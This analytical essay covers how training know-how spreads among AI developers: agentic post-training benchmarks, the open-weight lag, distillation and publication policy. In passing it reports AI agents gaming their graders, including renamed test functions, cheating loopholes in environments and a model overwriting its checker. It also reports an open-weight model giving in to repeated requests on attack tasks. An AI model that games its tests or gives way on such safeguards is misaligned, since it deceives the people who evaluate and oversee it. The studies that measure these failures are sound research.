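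Agent² RL-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Wanyi Chen and colleagues, is aimed at that gap. According to Gao and colleagues, the agent must design, implement, debug and run a reinforcement-learning pipeline within a fixed workspace and budget. This is much closer to the work of the ByteDance and Baidu engineers than fine-tuning is, because the agent has to get the generating program, the grader and the training program to work together. Because the budget is fixed, the benchmark is still more likely to expose faults that appear quickly, and an agent could do well without encountering the kind of leak that took several hundred steps to develop in the LoongSage team's software.

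### Know-how trained into weights

Most attempts to make agents better at post-training give them better instructions or tools. Gao and colleagues, from ByteDance and three universities, tried instead to train the skill into a model. Their collection of practice tasks, RSI-Dojo, appeared in November 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems.

To collect tasks, a program searched three years of papers from seven conferences, along with a public evaluation platform, for usable datasets and found 547 candidates. Agents then located the data, installed the software and checked that the scoring worked, which left 315 tasks. The last filter removed tasks with unstable scores or unusual hardware needs, and tasks that didn't separate strong models from weak ones. GPT-5-mini and a small base model had to score at least ten points apart on each task,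 and they could not both score above 80% or both below 20%. This left 281 tasks.

Gao and colleagues recorded strong models attempting these tasks as agents, with five hours for each task. The agents made beginners' mistakes. A base model has to learn to write a special marker when its answer is finished, and the engineer has to adjust the settings to match. In 23 of 100 sampled sessions, the agent got this wrong, so the trained model kept writing after it had answered the question. In 22 sessions the agent used too little data, and in 4 it never handed in a final model.

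The researchers wrote guidance for the agents on avoiding these mistakes. In another 100 sessions, cases of the marker error fell to 14, cases of too little data to 3 and cases of missing models to none. The share of sessions worth keeping rose from 42% to 56%. The researchers then threw out any session that showed the bad habits, involved cheating or failed to improve the model. They cut the remaining 324 sessions into 1,240 training examples and used these to fine-tune Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters.

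| Model acting as the agent | PostTrainBench score | Training rounds that improved the result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before | 13.08 | 25.0 |
| The same model after RSI-Dojo | 29.95 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.80 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.52 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.36 | 48.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model completed a valid training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations. Afterwards it did so in all 28 and improved the base model in 26. The score of a smaller, 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 7.72 to 16.46. Gao and colleagues tested all the models in the table the same way, on a weaker processor than the official one and with useful datasets downloaded in advance. Some of these datasets came from other agents' published runs, so part of the search for good data was already done.

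The choice of training sessions greatly affected scores on a shorter version of the benchmark. A model trained on sessions filtered only for good habits scored 30.66, one trained on sessions filtered only for good results scored 26.13, and one trained on sessions filtered for both scored 53.29. Models apparently learn poor habits from sessions that succeed by luck, and little from sessions with good habits but no result.

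### What it means to download a skill

A group that lacked this know-how used to have to hire someone who had it, work it out, or find software that made it unnecessary. RSI-Dojo adds a fourth option, a model with the know-how in its weights, which anyone who has the file can easily copy. Gao and colleagues published their code and data, and anyone can download the Qwen model they started from, so other groups can produce such a model themselves.

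The researchers passed on part of this know-how by describing in words a mistake they had noticed. Other models followed the description, and the Qwen model learned from recordings of what they did. It was then tested without the extra guidance. It had learned partly by example, as an apprentice does, which Polanyi and Collins thought necessary for skills that are hard to explain. Unlike the model, a human apprentice takes years to train and can work in only one laboratory at a time.

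*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a small Qwen model that learned to do machine-learning competition tasks through reinforcement learning and got the best final result on 8 of 12 tasks. Its result on each task is the best of 128 attempts, which raises its scores.

The Qwen model learned only what its examples contained. Large gains on the creative-writing benchmark often depend on distillation from a stronger model, but no recorded session used distillation, and the trained model was weak on that benchmark. Attempts at hard maths tasks rarely improved anything, so the filters removed them, and the model made no progress on AIME in the shorter benchmark. It mostly learned the basics, such as setting the end marker, using enough data, looking at failed cases before changing the recipe and testing on the full benchmark near the end. It scored 29.95,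 which is about where Rank and colleagues thought the easy part ends.

Those basics are still what an inexperienced group lacks. The method should also work for harder skills if someone has recordings of them. The companies that run large agentic training jobs presumably have thousands of sessions in which engineers and agents diagnose failing runs, but nothing comparable is public. Gao and colleagues list longer research tasks as future work, and they haven't used their model to train its own successor.

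### Measurements at the leading companies

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the figures probably leave out many that nobody thought an agent could do.

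Agents' success rates varied greatly by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates them at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing model-serving code, which generates text quickly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the researchers who use agents most run up $23,000 a day in charges.

Both numbers relate to the know-how needed for a training run. Agents can now do a good deal of the work of watching a run for signs of trouble, a skill that frameworks don't supply. They do badly at serving code, where much of the training-inference mismatch begins, but a follower can avoid most of that weakness by downloading vLLM or SGLang. OpenAI has to write new serving code because it works at the frontier, so the 25% probably reflects the difficulty of leading more than that of following.

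METR, which evaluates how capable AI systems are, measures the same trend from outside. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time barely changed.

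METR deliberately excludes tacit knowledge from its time-horizon measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained to be fair to both people and machines, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with the code. A two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. The measure is therefore a better guide to what an agent can do from a complete description than to what it can do from a typical paper.

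METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation resembles designing a grader, because both require deciding what a good result looks like and foreseeing how an agent might get the score without achieving it.

Agents also find it hard to improve a recipe that experts have polished. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) counted four records between late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an AI agent together with a person. It judged that none was a deep advance, though the same was true of many recent human records. Three months later, in July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. Its own trials of agents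 on the contest, which cost over $10,000, put their "expenditure horizon", a dollar measure of how far agents can compete with human work, between zero and $3,000. A follower has an easier job than the contestants, because the improvements it lacks already exist.

### Know-how written down for machines

Companies that use agents have a new reason to write down what their engineers know, because an agent has no access to past conversations or failed runs unless someone gives it a record. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that had its coding agent write the code. When the agent failed, the engineers asked what was missing and how to make it "both legible and enforceable for the agent". The answer might be a document, a tool or an automatic check, each of which is easier to copy than an engineer's habit.

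Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents now do some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and that researchers use the human support channels less. Engineers usually share relational knowledge through such informal channels. Agents still rarely did high-level planning.

All this writing makes a company's know-how easier to steal or leak, but doesn't make it public. In November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains little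 of the evidence for this. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, some of its advantage could be written down in a report, which makes that part secret rather than tacit.

### From a small job to a large agentic run

The successes of PaperRepro and RSI-Dojo depend on attempts that use few resources. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 went through about 19 rounds of training per task and the RSI-Dojo model about 6. Large agentic training runs cannot be repeated nearly that many times.

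| | A PostTrainBench task | LoongSage's software-engineering run |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1 | 64 |
| Method | Mostly imitation of examples | Reinforcement learning |
| Time | Up to 10 hours in all | Over an hour for each step |
| Grader | Supplied with the task | Somebody has to build and check it |
| Typical fault | An error message or garbled answers | A slow leak, or scrambled weights and no error |

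At LoongSage's pace, a run completes seven or eight steps in ten hours. The maths runs that collapsed because of the training-inference mismatch did so after about 300 steps, which would take at least two weeks. An agent that learns by trial and error would need 64 processors for months to see a handful of such failures.

This doesn't rule out agents handling large runs, because engineers don't learn everything at full scale either. The experiments that isolated the mismatch used small models, and an agent could run them itself. It could also check for the faults that the LoongSage team and Verma have described, record both sets of probabilities from the first step and run every grader against the reference fix. Agents follow explicit instructions like these well, but the instructions are least likely to help with a fault that nobody has described and that appears only at full scale.

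The other difference is in the reward, because PostTrainBench supplies a benchmark and a judge that looks for cheating, while a group that trains its own agent has to supply both. If the group hands that job to an AI agent, it also has to notice when the agent takes a shortcut. Opus 4.6's renamed test functions would have looked like ordinary training data to anyone who didn't know the benchmark well, so a group that uses agents because it lacks experienced engineers would have trouble catching this.

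## How long missing know-how holds followers back

Experiments on single runs can't show how long missing know-how delays a follower overall. The best outside evidence is the gap between closed models, available only through the developer's own services, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Most companies that publish weights are followers, so the age of the closed model they have just matched gives a rough idea of how far behind they are.

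Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, makes this comparison with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

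In cybersecurity the gap is about twice as wide. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, combines several security tests into one index. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for its GPT-5.5 from April, and notes that some scores are based on only a few tests.

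Other measurements fall between these or beyond them. Epoch AI also has a general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers 70 short security tasks and a few simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private.

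| What the models did | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 |
| General index, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Longest tasks completed | Mozilla | 4.4 |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |
| Short security tasks | AISI | 4 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | Nearly 7 |
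| Security index | Barry | 6 to 7 |

The private benchmarks suggest that public scores make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. It is less clear whether followers are further behind on long tasks, which depend most on agentic training. AISI found a longer lag on its simulated networks, but it regards them as weaker evidence because there are few of them. Mozilla's figure for task length is close to the general average.

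### What the gap can and cannot bound

Missing know-how is only one possible reason for a gap. A follower may have fewer processors or worse data, or may prefer to make models that are cheap to run. Meanwhile, published code, experienced recruits and text copied from stronger models all save it time. If these effects simply added up, the lag would be

$$L=K+C+D+X-S$$

where $K$ is the delay that missing know-how would cause a follower with no outside help, $C$, $D$ and $X$ are the delays from compute, data and choice, and $S$ is the time that outside help saves.

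After the help, missing know-how still delays a follower by $K-S$, which can't be longer than $L$ unless one of the other delays is negative. If the lag is three months and compute and data account for two of them, missing know-how accounts for the other month. But if the help saved a year, $K$ would be 13 months. Nobody has measured $S$, so we can't tell from the lag how long a follower would take without anyone else's code, staff or models.

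Adding the delays is also a simplification, because a company can use compute to acquire know-how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments presumably repeat what the leaders already know, so a shortage of know-how can look like a shortage of compute.

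The same essay points out that a follower who understood a new closed model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. That training time alone could account for the whole general lag. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 in only 64 days, so it probably either started work before it saw the model or needed only a short run to improve a model it already had.

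The real lag could also be longer than three months. Raschka's method measures it from when the public can use a closed model, and he notes that companies may have reached the same score earlier in private. If the leader held its model back for two months and the follower published at once, a measured lag of three months would be a real lag of five.

These lags also measure how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current position. Someone preparing for a new capability needs the second number, which is a forecast. In July, AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability made by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. By late October, GLM-5.3 still scored below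 both, so followers needed more than six months in this case.

A steady lag can hide a growing difference in ability. Mozilla's 4.4 months correspond to closed models completing tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, if the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months:

$$2^{4.4/5.5}\approx1.74$$

If the length doubled every four months instead, the same lag would mean a factor of about 2.1.

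The time followers need also varies from one advance to the next. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Its essay gives two cases in which followers had to work from limited public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first, o1. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days behind. In both cases the followers knew that the result was possible, which had also helped the later nuclear programmes.

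Together, the figures suggest that missing know-how now sets the strongest followers back by no more than a few months on general ability and perhaps half a year on the hardest security tasks. These followers are the world's best open-weight developers, which have money and code and can learn from other companies' models, so others will probably take longer.

### Staff and trade secrets

If know-how were mainly in engineers' heads, a company would catch up by hiring from the leaders and would struggle without those hires. Returning scientists helped several countries build nuclear weapons, and AI companies behave as if people matter. Epoch AI's essay estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

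Recruitment doesn't clearly favour followers, though. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, but the leading companies also hire from their rivals and from universities. A company that can pay more and offer more processors will probably gain more know-how than it loses. Meta should be a good test, because it had plenty of money and processors when it recruited heavily for its Superintelligence Labs. According to the essay, it was still too early in April 2026 to judge the result.

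DeepSeek is the best-documented test, and it counts against the prediction. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of people named in the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. The 49 were spread over 65 American institutions, with no more than three from any one. So DeepSeek did not get its training methods from a group of engineers who had left one American company together.

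The data are rough. They come from a public catalogue of research papers, which may have merged researchers who share a name. Some of the listed affiliations are unlikely for people who train language models, including a children's hospital, a drug company and a society for optics. Such errors would add false foreign affiliations, so the share of staff who trained only in China would be even higher than the data show. Career records also don't show what anyone learned, whom they talked to or whether they had ever worked on a large training run.

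Zegart and Johnston emphasise how much China gained from researchers who went to the United States and came back. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution gives this some support. It covers seven papers with 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had worked only in China, compared with ten of the 31 who contributed to every paper. Experience abroad therefore seems more common in the core team than among the rest, unless many of the 31 have incomplete records.

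That core is a plausible source of know-how. The earlier study also found 31 people who contributed to every paper, so a group of that size stayed together while DeepSeek went from its first language model to V4. They could learn from their own failed runs, and some of what they learned, including GRPO, was new to everyone else.

Some of what a departing employee could take is information rather than skill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, remarked in 2025 that some valuable secrets amount to a few lines of code. He has a commercial reason to stress the danger of theft, but the claim is believable. The common correction for training-inference mismatch is about that long, and ByteDance's engineers learned that they needed one only after several failed runs. Somebody could memorise such a secret and pass it on in a minute, but it would be useful only to a company with the surrounding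 software and enough experience to see where the lines belong.

Trade-secret law protects knowledge recorded in files better than it protects skill, because a court can examine copied files but not an engineer's sense of what to try next. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. One prosecution can't show how often such theft happens or whether the companies benefited.

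### Copying results by distillation

A follower can also obtain a strong model's behaviour without learning how its developer produced it. It sends the model questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. People call this distillation, although it is cruder than the multi-teacher method that DeepSeek and Nvidia use. Those companies own their teachers and can see the probability of every possible token, whereas an outsider usually gets only the text. Training then maximises

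$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

where $q$ is a question, $o_t$ is the $t$-th token of the stronger model's answer, $o_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $T$ is the answer's length.

This formula contains no reward and no ratio between two sets of probabilities, so the follower avoids the hardest parts of reward design and the mismatch that ruins reinforcement-learning runs. The follower could record a stronger agent fixing the leap-day bug and train its own model on the recording. That model might learn to run the tests before it stops, though nobody at the follower's company would know which reward had produced that behavior in the original agent.

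Chinese researchers have openly described using the output of US models to train other models. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such work.

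Distillation takes little data. Epoch AI estimates in an essay that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. How well the student model performs depends heavily on its size, as DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen show.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME, hard maths (%) | GPQA, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
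| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Distilled student | 32 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled student | 14 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Distilled student | 7 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The essay's guess is that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. A model that has to act in many environments probably needs to learn by trial and error, so a follower would still have to build environments and run reinforcement learning itself.

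American officials think distillation explains much more than this. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it significantly shortened their timelines and lowered their costs. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason".

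The scale of the copying is better established than its effect. Lawfare reports Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies evidently thought the answers were worth a lot of trouble, but the count doesn't show how good their models would have been without them. DeepSeek's published methods work and other companies have adopted them, so it has know-how of its own. Supporting the officials' stronger claim would require comparing models trained with and without the copied text, and neither side has published such a comparison.

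Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. Blocking it may provide a rough test of how much the followers know. If the lag widens soon afterward, distillation probably accounted for much of the followers' progress. If it stays at three or four months, they know more than the officials think.

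### Which shortage stops each follower first

A well-funded laboratory can hire experienced people, pay for failed runs and build its own environments. Missing know-how still delays it, but compute limits the Chinese companies more. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, and American export controls restrict which chips they can buy. According to an Epoch AI essay, copying methods probably cannot make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because the leaders can copy the followers too.

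Amazon rents out computing power on an enormous scale, yet its model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out, almost three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Something other than a shortage of processors must have held it back. Amazon may have lacked know-how, started late, set a modest budget for this one model, or been reluctant to train on American competitors' outputs. A laboratory that has everything else may still lack users, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from theirs.

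*A start-up* that wants an agent for one job can download a strong model and a framework, and the training needn't cost much. DeepSWE's run, for example, cost about $18,000. Two researchers on the $350,000 salaries that leading companies pay would cost as much in a year as about 39 such runs. The first shortage is therefore people who can choose tasks, write graders and read transcripts, followed by data. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter post based on conversations about Chinese companies, describes a way to spend less on data. Instead of paying $10 million for a training set, a company distils a model that someone else trained on it and buys $1 million to $2 million of extra labelled examples, aiming for 80% to 90% of that model's ability. These figures are hearsay, but they show why a start-up might accept a slightly worse model.

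*A university group* has time to study failures and people who can learn the craft, but few processors. One server with eight processors would need 48 days to repeat DeepSWE's run, and a mistake on day 40 would be hard to recover from. Groups with that little compute do better with smaller models or stronger starting points, as ThunderSync did with 234 processor-hours. Researchers also often leave universities for companies with more compute, so a university may have to teach the same know-how again every few years.

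A small malicious group doesn't need training know-how if somebody else publishes a capable model. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. Long attempts on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they roughly matched. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

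Such a group still has to be able to use what it downloads. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of a 32-step attack on a simulated network with no defenders. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Professional researchers ran the Firefox test, and a group without their skills might get much less from the same model. The group also needs suitable machines, though consumer hardware may soon be enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on such hardware match the best closed models within a year or less.

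Missing know-how may add months of work for the first group to train a dangerous capability into an open-weight model. Everyone who downloads the model skips that work, and how long they wait depends on when companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot publish the weights.

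## What policy can and cannot rest on tacit knowledge

Missing know-how now delays the strongest followers by months, so any policy that relies on the delay has only months to work. People who agree about the delay draw different conclusions. Some think researchers can publish freely because papers contain so little of this know-how. Others would publish the papers but hold back the working code, or guard the leading companies' staff and records. Still others expect the delay to end and want governments to use it to prepare.

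### Who gains from a paper and who gains from code

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why the effect of a publication depends on the reader's capability. It changes little for readers who could have made the discovery alone or who can't apply it. It matters most to those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An idea helps strong groups that had almost reached it, code helps weaker groups that could not have written it, and model weights help groups that can't afford the training.

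Suppose three groups want to train an agent that repairs software. The first has nothing to go on, the second has a paper without code, and the third has the paper and a maintained framework with tested configuration files. The table gives each group's chance of success within a year, using invented figures that follow the pattern Shevlane and Dafoe describe.

| Group | Nothing (%) | Paper only (%) | Paper and framework (%) |
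|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Well-funded follower | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Small group | 1 | 5 | 40 |

The paper adds 30 points for the well-funded follower but only 4 for the small group, which then gains 35 from the framework.

Real cases fit this pattern. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. They seemed to lack the insight that such a model would be so useful, and a paper can convey that by itself. Verma, by contrast, could not rescue a collapsing run with papers alone.

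### Publishing freely

The best case for free publication comes from biology. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that written protocols contain only part of what their authors know. One Soviet factory had extensive instructions and samples but needed five years and on-site help from the designers to produce a weapon. She wants governments to focus on making expertise harder to acquire rather than regulate a new technology as their first response. By analogy, a government that applied her advice to AI would not restrict the publication of papers.

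Relying on tacit knowledge to slow the spread of training methods works against a small group that has a paper and no code. It works less well against a well-funded follower, who already has most of the expertise, and it fails when the method is released as a software framework. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that laboratories have to adapt a protocol to the local water and equipment. Software also needs some adapting to an unusual cluster, but on matching machines it runs as it did for its developers.

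Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for training environments, favours openness for almost the opposite reason. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, its researchers Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann say they want to give every company the tools of a frontier laboratory. Hagemann says some large companies may have nobody who can debug a cluster of processors. Such companies do need help, though Prime Intellect earns money from them.

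The two reasons can't both justify the same release. If people learned little from a framework, releasing it would do little for the companies Prime Intellect wants to help. Anyone who defends publishing it has to argue that the benefits outweigh the help it gives to careless or malicious users.

Engineers also soon turn useful published ideas into code. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing research without code often prompts others to make it easier to apply. The ByteDance engineers' remedy for training-inference mismatch was in verl within four weeks, and agents that rebuild methods from papers will make this process faster still.

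### Holding back the code

Publishing a paper but withholding its code would let ideas circulate while delaying the groups least able to write their own software. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described hypothetical institutions that would hold back a publication until safeguards were ready, while still crediting the researchers for being first. It left open how much skill someone needs to recreate a capability from code or from pseudocode.

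Holding back code would not be a drastic change. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) observed that few researchers or laboratories always published systems that others could run, or enough detail to replicate the work easily.

OpenAI tried a version of the policy in 2019, when it published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but released the larger models only in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews and describes a similar attempt by Microsoft. The company shared its chatbot DialoGPT without the code that retrieves its replies, because the replies could be offensive, but users could find substitutes for the missing code online. Shevlane concludes that partial release has no "sweet spot" at which people know enough for good uses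 but not for harmful ones.

It is too late to withhold the frameworks for agentic training, because verl and slime are already public and nobody can recall the copies. The policy can apply only to new releases, and environments are better candidates for it than training software. The software is the same for every subject, whereas a collection of vulnerable servers with graders trains an agent specifically to break into them.

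A developer who considers withholding something will usually hear that others are about to publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that every researcher can say this, so researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that $k$ groups could publish the same method, and that each would take $m$ months on average and is equally likely to publish in any month. If the groups act independently, the average wait until the first publication is

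$$\text{wait}=\frac{m}{k}$$

With five groups and an average of ten months each, the method appears after two months on average. If one group holds back, the average wait rises by only half a month. If four hold back, it rises to ten months. The policy therefore needs an agreement among most of the capable groups, which now include Chinese companies, American companies and universities on several continents.

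Their incentives work against an agreement. *Publication decisions for large language models*, a companion to the Rethink Priorities study, found that researchers at leading laboratories had strong reasons to publish their settings and training details, and that this significantly affected the spread of models like GPT-3. Developers still publish hard-won know-how. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, describes how the team had an agent look for ways to cheat in its environments. The agent found many that the team had not seen during training. The team closed these loopholes and repeated the search until the agent found no more.

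### The price of withholding

Safety researchers outside the leading companies depend on released methods. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can be kept from misbehaving in other ways. The team first trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good values, then used GRPO to train it on 103 problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The documents did not prevent the other misbehavior. The team needed downloadable weights, a published algorithm and problems from public benchmarks. Without these, the team would have had to build its own or leave the question to the companies.

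Open environments are also easier to correct. During a single training run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some of the faults they found were in public collections: SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another collection lacked reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed. The next user can look for the same faults, while faults in a private environment may last for years because nobody outside can audit it.

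*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how a team can weigh the danger of each release separately. The team published an environment in which a model can cheat by overwriting the program that checks its answers. The team reasoned that the tricks were already public, that the environment was too simple to be useful in an attack, and that the release included defences, such as keeping the checking program where the model can't edit it. A general ban on publishing code that demonstrates cheating would have blocked this release.

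Universities and smaller companies would lose time more than access to ideas. Without verl, the group that trained a strong coding agent on one server would first have had to write and debug a training system. But researchers might accept a short delay. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of people in machine learning, support fell when the question turned to requiring researchers to share code, data or trained models. Respondents thought the field should encourage this sharing but not require it. The survey is old and did not ask about bans.

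### Guarding people, logs and internal tools

A company can publish its papers and even its framework and still keep the records of failed runs, the private graders and the people who know what to try next. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how governments could use this to support an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. One proposal is to secure the methods and data of leading organisations, including their training environments, so that outsiders learn only what the open community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. Other proposals include resident auditors and a review of papers before publication. A draft treaty that Scher uses as a framework, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), discusses the American rule on "deemed exports", which treats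 telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as exporting it.

Scher admits that guarding secrets would only delay a forbidden project, and that the secrets are often small and hard to secure. Research that Scher cites found that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed less computing power than eight H100 processors supply. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, and testing them at that scale takes enough processors to be easier to detect.

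When a paper is published without code, guarding the people and logs behind it would withhold the information followers most need, about what failed and which options were rejected. If the framework is public too, this policy protects less, mainly the graders and the engineers' judgement. But RSI-Dojo has made the logs more valuable, because a model can learn part of the engineers' skill from them. A thief could then copy files instead of recruiting the engineers. Scher expects that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only computing power.

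Secrecy also hides things the public needs to know. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Some of that fear is probably justified, since an evaluation that explains why a model behaves badly may also explain how its developer trained it. But a company with that control can also use it to remove findings that are merely embarrassing.

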